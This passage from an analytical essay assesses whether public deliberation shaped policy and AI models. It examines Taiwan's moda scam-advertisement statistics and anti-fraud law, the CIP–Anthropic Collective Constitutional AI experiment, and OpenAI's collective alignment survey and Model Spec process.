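The 94% figure matches one in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *114年度施政績效報告*, its performance report for 2025. Since December 2023, the ministry has scanned advertising platforms for high-risk advertisements. The number of impersonation advertisements the scan caught fell 94% from the worst week of 2024 to an average week in December 2025. The figure doesn't measure victims or money lost, and it isn't limited to deepfakes. The number caught would also fall if scammers learned to evade the scan.

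The Ministry of Digital Affairs counts high-risk investment advertisements separately. The January figures in the table below come from its report to parliament, *業務概況報告* (2025).

| Advertisements caught per week | Worst week of 2024 | Average, January 2025 | Average, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 38,139 | 902 | 2,278 |
| High-risk investment | 77,484 | 5,282 | 1,749 |

Comparing the worst week of one year with an average week of the next exaggerates any fall. The timing is a bigger problem for Tang's account, which links the fall to the identity checks that became compulsory in January 2025. The impersonation count was already 98% below its peak by that month, and it then more than doubled by December. The investment count fits the account better, since it fell by another two-thirds during 2025.

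The Act could have started to work before January, because some of its supporting rules took effect on 30 November 2024 and platforms may have started checking advertisers early. But the ministry doesn't say when the worst week was, so it's unclear how much of the fall came before the Act.

Several other things happened over the same period:

- In late May 2024, before parliament had passed the Act, moda opened a mailbox where public figures could report impersonation. By 30 August it had reporting arrangements with 44 of them, some of whom said the problem was coming under control, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數發部與Google、LINE及Meta公私協力 強化網路防詐措施* (2024).
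- Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan on its own initiative between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs reports. The Act may have encouraged this, but Meta's count starts before the Act existed.
- Scam calls and texts fell by 37% in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan* (2026). Rules on advertising can't easily explain that, so fraud may have been declining more widely.

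Other official counts look worse. The journalist 陳 (2025) reported that Taiwan's financial regulator collected 7.1% more reports of scams on Meta and Google in the first five months of 2025 than in the same period a year earlier. Moda's reporting site received 532,743 reports in its first 15 months, through the end of 2025. By 17 July 2026 the total had passed one million, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud*.

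Reports can rise because people have become more alert or because more of them know about the site, so these numbers don't show that fraud grew. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem is "all but solved". In 2026 the ministry also asked platforms to warn users about suspicious private messages and friend requests, which checks on advertisers do little to prevent. The Act probably helped to reduce scam advertisements, but the 94% figure doesn't show by how much.

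### Did the poll help the Act through parliament?

Supporters argue more convincingly that the poll showed public consent than that it was the source of the measures. Tang points out that no party held a majority in 2024, yet parliament passed the Act without delay. On this reading, legislators who feared that voters would see tough rules for platforms as censorship could point to a cross-section of citizens who had heard both sides and still wanted large fines.

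This is plausible, and nine weeks from cabinet approval to final passage is quick. But an obvious rival explanation is that fraud had become a serious public grievance, and few politicians want to be seen opposing a law against it, regardless of poll results. According to the Taipei Times, reported losses rose from NT$4.25 billion in 2020 to more than NT$8.8 billion in 2023.

Parliament had also unanimously approved an earlier amendment that set prison terms of up to seven years for deepfake fraud, according to Shan's *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud*. When Hung criticised moda in 2025, he complained that it enforced the Act too slowly. The poll may still have had some influence, but this record suggests that there was little opposition for it to overcome. The case for its influence would be much stronger with evidence that legislators cited the results or changed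 their positions because of them.

### The AI Basic Act and the end of the assemblies

Moda had said that its assemblies would also inform an AI Basic Act, a law setting general principles for AI. The cabinet gave moda charge of the bill only on 26 February 2025, nine months after Tang had left, and approved it on 28 August. In its October report to parliament, *業務概況報告* (2025), the Ministry of Digital Affairs promised to discuss the bill with the political parties and the wider public, but it didn't mention the assemblies in its account of the bill. That summer, it had invited 57 experts from industry, universities and research institutes to advise on AI development and data governance.

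Some ideas from the assemblies may have reached the bill anyway. This would be hard to show from the bill's wording, because participants mostly backed principles that governments elsewhere had also adopted, such as human oversight and clear labelling.

After the 2024 poll, moda promised to hold more events like it. Its performance report for 2025 lists expert seminars, a hackathon and surveys with more than 8,000 responses, but no citizens' assembly. The surveys covered subjects such as people's readiness for AI and involved no deliberation.

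The assemblies' recommendations didn't bind the government, and neither did the results of vTaiwan, the earlier consultation process that took up the Uber dispute in 2015. In both cases, the effect depended on whether officials wanted to use the results. Binding recommendations would be hard to justify from a sample with so many graduates. A more modest remedy would be to require the responsible minister to answer each recommendation in writing, so that outsiders could at least check which ones the government had used.

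## Whether public input changes the models that labs build

The second half of the fourth premise is that public judgments can change models. CIP and Anthropic showed in 2023 that this is possible. They trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had voted for, and it behaved somewhat differently from a model trained on Anthropic's own text. Effects on the products people use have been much harder to find. Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked outsiders for their views, but their staff still write the value documents and decide what goes in.

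### Taiwan's route to the labs

moda relied on persuasion to reach foreign developers. At the April 2024 meeting, the technology companies agreed that AI must be trustworthy, accurate and secure, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports. They also presented safeguards that they had introduced or were about to introduce, such as SynthID, a technology for detecting AI-generated content.

These results are weak evidence that public input changes models. No company would argue for inaccurate AI. The meeting also came so soon after the deliberative poll that the companies had probably begun work on the safeguards before any citizen asked for them. The AI evaluation centre, whose tests the companies welcomed in principle, had opened before the poll too, in December 2023. The ministry's account of the meeting doesn't name the companies or mention a promise to change a model. Stronger evidence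 would be a developer retraining a model after it failed one of the centre's tests.

### An experiment with a public constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the most direct test of the premise. The team, from CIP and Anthropic, evaluated a method it had designed itself.

They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools didn't allow them to match by race. They also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

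Participants voted in Polis on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding new statements. The process produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

The researchers then turned the statements into a constitution:

1. They cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant.
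2. They ranked the rest by Polis's score for agreement across groups and kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution.
3. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The cut-off score in the second step was 0.723. Polis had found two groups of voters, so a statement with about 85% support in both would just pass, and one with less than 72% support in either group would fail.

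Finally, Anthropic trained two models, one on the public's constitution and one on the company's own. Everything else was the same, including the underlying data and the number of training steps.

The researchers disclose the choices they made, and some of these mattered. For example, they removed the statement that AI "should report illegal activity" because rewriting a constitution would not give the model a way to report a crime. This was a sensible technical judgment about a chatbot in 2023. But an AI agent with access to email can report a crime, so removing the statement today would take an ethical question away from the public.

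The researchers also didn't ask participants which principle should take priority when two conflict. They left that to the model, and they acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input.

### What the public's text changed

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and it tended to encourage good behaviour where Anthropic's discouraged bad behaviour. It also covered making answers accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's did not specifically mention.

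The two models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Anthropic's scored 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores were 85.6% and 85.2%. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability.

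Human raters found the models about equally helpful. They scored Anthropic's model 22 points higher on a second measure, but Huang and colleagues call this measure "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model did better. The gap is small either way. On the usual version of the scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons.

The difference was easier to see in some individual answers. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while Anthropic's refused to answer. But the public's model declined to answer political opinion questions more often. As a result, its answers resembled those of Americans slightly less than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. This could still reflect the public's wishes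 if people want a chatbot to be impartial rather than repeat their own opinions.

The experiment shows that members of the public can supply a usable constitution without a measurable loss in the model's capability. The improvement on bias may not have come from consulting the public, since Anthropic's staff could have stressed impartiality and accessibility in a text of their own. The researchers also trained only one model on each text, and they had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

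### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic appears to have added at least one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. That is an effect on a commercial product, though a small one compared with the 95 ideas in the public's text.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote the current document, *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published that January. Several Claude models gave feedback and drafted some passages. The acknowledgements name 16 outside commenters, including the philosopher Will MacAskill and the Catholic bishop Paul Tighe. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but no survey or vote. It plans to consult more experts, in fields such as law and theology, and hopes that an outside community will form to criticise documents like this one.

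The public experiment may still have had an indirect influence. The staff whom Askell and colleagues thank for feedback include Esin Durmus, Deep Ganguli and Alex Tamkin, who all worked on the experiment.

The new document is also harder to write with public input. The old constitution was a list of separate principles, which a Polis survey can produce by having people vote on single sentences. That method can't produce the new document, an essay of more than 70 pages. Anthropic now prefers to explain its reasons at length because it thinks a model that understands them will judge new situations better.

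One way to avoid this is to let the public set the aims and have experts write the rules, which Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) tested in *Chain of Alignment*. They argue that vague principles take power away from the public, because whoever applies a principle such as choosing the answer with "the most good qualities" must first decide which qualities are good.

Roughly 600 Americans and seven mental health experts were asked what a chatbot should try to achieve when people ask it about mental health. The experts refined the aims before the public voted on them, and support ranged from 96% to 98%. The experts then wrote detailed rules for meeting the aims, and a language model used those rules to grade 65 chatbot answers. Its grades correlated closely with the experts' judgments (0.84).

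This division of labour is promising, but nobody in the study trained a model on the rules. The near-unanimous support is also less impressive than it looks. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to keep users safe and respect their privacy, for instance, but it is harder to decide what the chatbot should do when it can't do both. If experts settle that question in the rules, they are choosing values themselves.

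In May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it had held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. According to a Russian-language summary of the announcement, Anthropic meant the discussions to affect Claude's constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests for. The discussions prompted at least one experiment, in which giving Claude access to a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments noticeably reduced unwanted behaviour.

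That is a clearer link between a conversation and a model's behaviour than anything in the Taiwanese record. But Anthropic chose whom to invite, and a theologian with a good idea is acting as an expert adviser, so the example is not enough to make the case for public choice.

### What OpenAI did with public input

The Collective Intelligence Project says the 2023 risk survey with OpenAI produced a ranked list of the risks that most concerned Americans. OpenAI's main 2025 and 2026 accounts of its public-input work don't mention the survey, so its effect on the company's tests and releases is unclear.

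OpenAI has since run its own consultations. In 2024, it invited comments on the first Model Spec through a web form, VentureBeat reported. In February 2025, OpenAI said it wanted to consider much broader public input and was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

OpenAI published the results in *Collective alignment* in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and gave their reasons. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two rankings.

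People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. It is hard to tell how strongly this supports the Spec without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. OpenAI also points out that the ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text of the Spec.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main outcomes:

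| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content written for a broad audience | Adopted, as a clarification |
| More freedom to produce political content tailored to particular people | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until it had done more research and product work |

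OpenAI calls a change a "clarification" when it fits the Spec's existing principles. On this evidence, OpenAI improved the Spec's wording where the public already agreed with the company, but didn't adopt the public's view where they disagreed.

The Spec's structure limits the public's influence further. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt proposals about rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Hard rules that no user can override are at the top, and defaults that users can change by asking are at the bottom. The public therefore has the most influence over behaviour that each user can already control. Public input on defaults still matters, because many people never change them, but users need it more for hard rules, which they have no other way to change.

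*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how OpenAI normally revises the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one input, along with problems that staff find during testing, changes in safety policy and new products.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which arranges the Spec's guidance under five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. If OpenAI followed the process it had described in March, its own staff approved the new version. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company said it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the model within them.

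Faithfulness to human intent, which could be mistaken for public control, gives each person more power over their own conversation without giving citizens a say in the limits that apply to everyone.

### How much power did participants have?

A lab could give the public one of three levels of power. It could consult people and then do as it liked, commit to responding publicly with reasons for whatever it rejected, or let them cast a binding vote. No project gave the public a binding vote on a commercial model.

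| Project | Level reached |
|---|---|
| Taiwan's 2024 poll | Consultation by moda, which passed citizens' views on to the companies |
| CIP and OpenAI's risk survey, 2023 | Consultation |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Consultation on Anthropic's products, although votes largely decided the experimental constitution |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Consultation with a public response, which OpenAI gave voluntarily |
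| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Consultation of outside experts |
| Anthropic's discussions, 2026 | Consultation of invited groups |

One complaint is that the labs choose the question and can ignore the answer. OpenAI selected the prompts in its survey and refused or deferred two popular requests. In its defence, participants judged each answer in isolation, and someone who likes one tailored political message may not have thought about a campaign that sends out millions. Both requests would also have made the model more permissive. Critics usually worry that a company will override a cautious public for profit, but here OpenAI was more cautious than the participants.

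OpenAI may well have been right on both points. But it judged its own reasons, and participants who found them weak had nobody to appeal to. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

Consultation can also make decisions that a company has already made look democratic, which critics call "participation-washing". OpenAI's main finding, that people largely agree with its Spec, is open to this suspicion. But a company that only wanted approval would have had little reason to publish its data or the requests it refused. OpenAI itself says that a process with so many automated steps may not offer enough legitimacy. A fair test is whether different answers from the public would have changed the document. It seems they would have changed small points of wording, but there is no evidence that they would have changed the hard rules.

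It doesn't follow that labs should hold binding votes now, because neither the 2023 experiment nor OpenAI's survey asked people to weigh principles against each other or gave them much time to deliberate. A duty for labs to respond to public input is easier to defend. OpenAI has shown that a lab can publish which proposals it rejected and why, and a law or an agreement with an outside body could require labs to do so every time.

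### Minorities and other countries

A public vote could produce rules that suit the majority at a minority's expense. The 2023 experiment had some protection against this, because a statement needed strong support in both groups of voters. But Polis forms its groups from voting patterns, so a small minority could be spread across both groups and unable to block a statement. The researchers also couldn't check the results by race. Konya and colleagues had a better safeguard, because they measured support separately by age, ethnicity, religion, political party and other characteristics. At least 92% of every segment backed the aims.

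The strongest reply is that ordinary Americans asked for a model that adapts to people with disabilities, a principle missing from Anthropic's own constitution. A small group of staff can overlook a minority just as a majority can. But requiring broad agreement filters out the most divisive questions, which are the ones where a lab most needs guidance.

The other difficulty is that people use these models all over the world. Huang and colleagues accept that their American constitution probably wouldn't reflect other publics. OpenAI surveyed people in more countries, but about a third of them lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. Anthropic has asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they want from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Many of them wanted more time for life outside work, which gives little guidance on when a model should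 refuse a request. The survey left out people who don't use Claude, including those whom other organisations use it to assess.

A survey of Americans can't justify one set of values for everyone, but it can still improve on leaving the choice to a lab's staff, who are an even narrower sample of humanity.

OpenAI has raised the possibility of several sets of defaults for people with different values. Tang goes further in a talk on archive.tw, saying that any community can run its own Alignment Assembly, tune a local model on the results and see whether that model serves the community better. People would then have real control without needing a lab's permission, and this suits Taiwan better than waiting for foreign companies to respond. But a local model can't settle rules that have to hold everywhere, such as a refusal to help build biological weapons, because one permissive model would defeat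 them.
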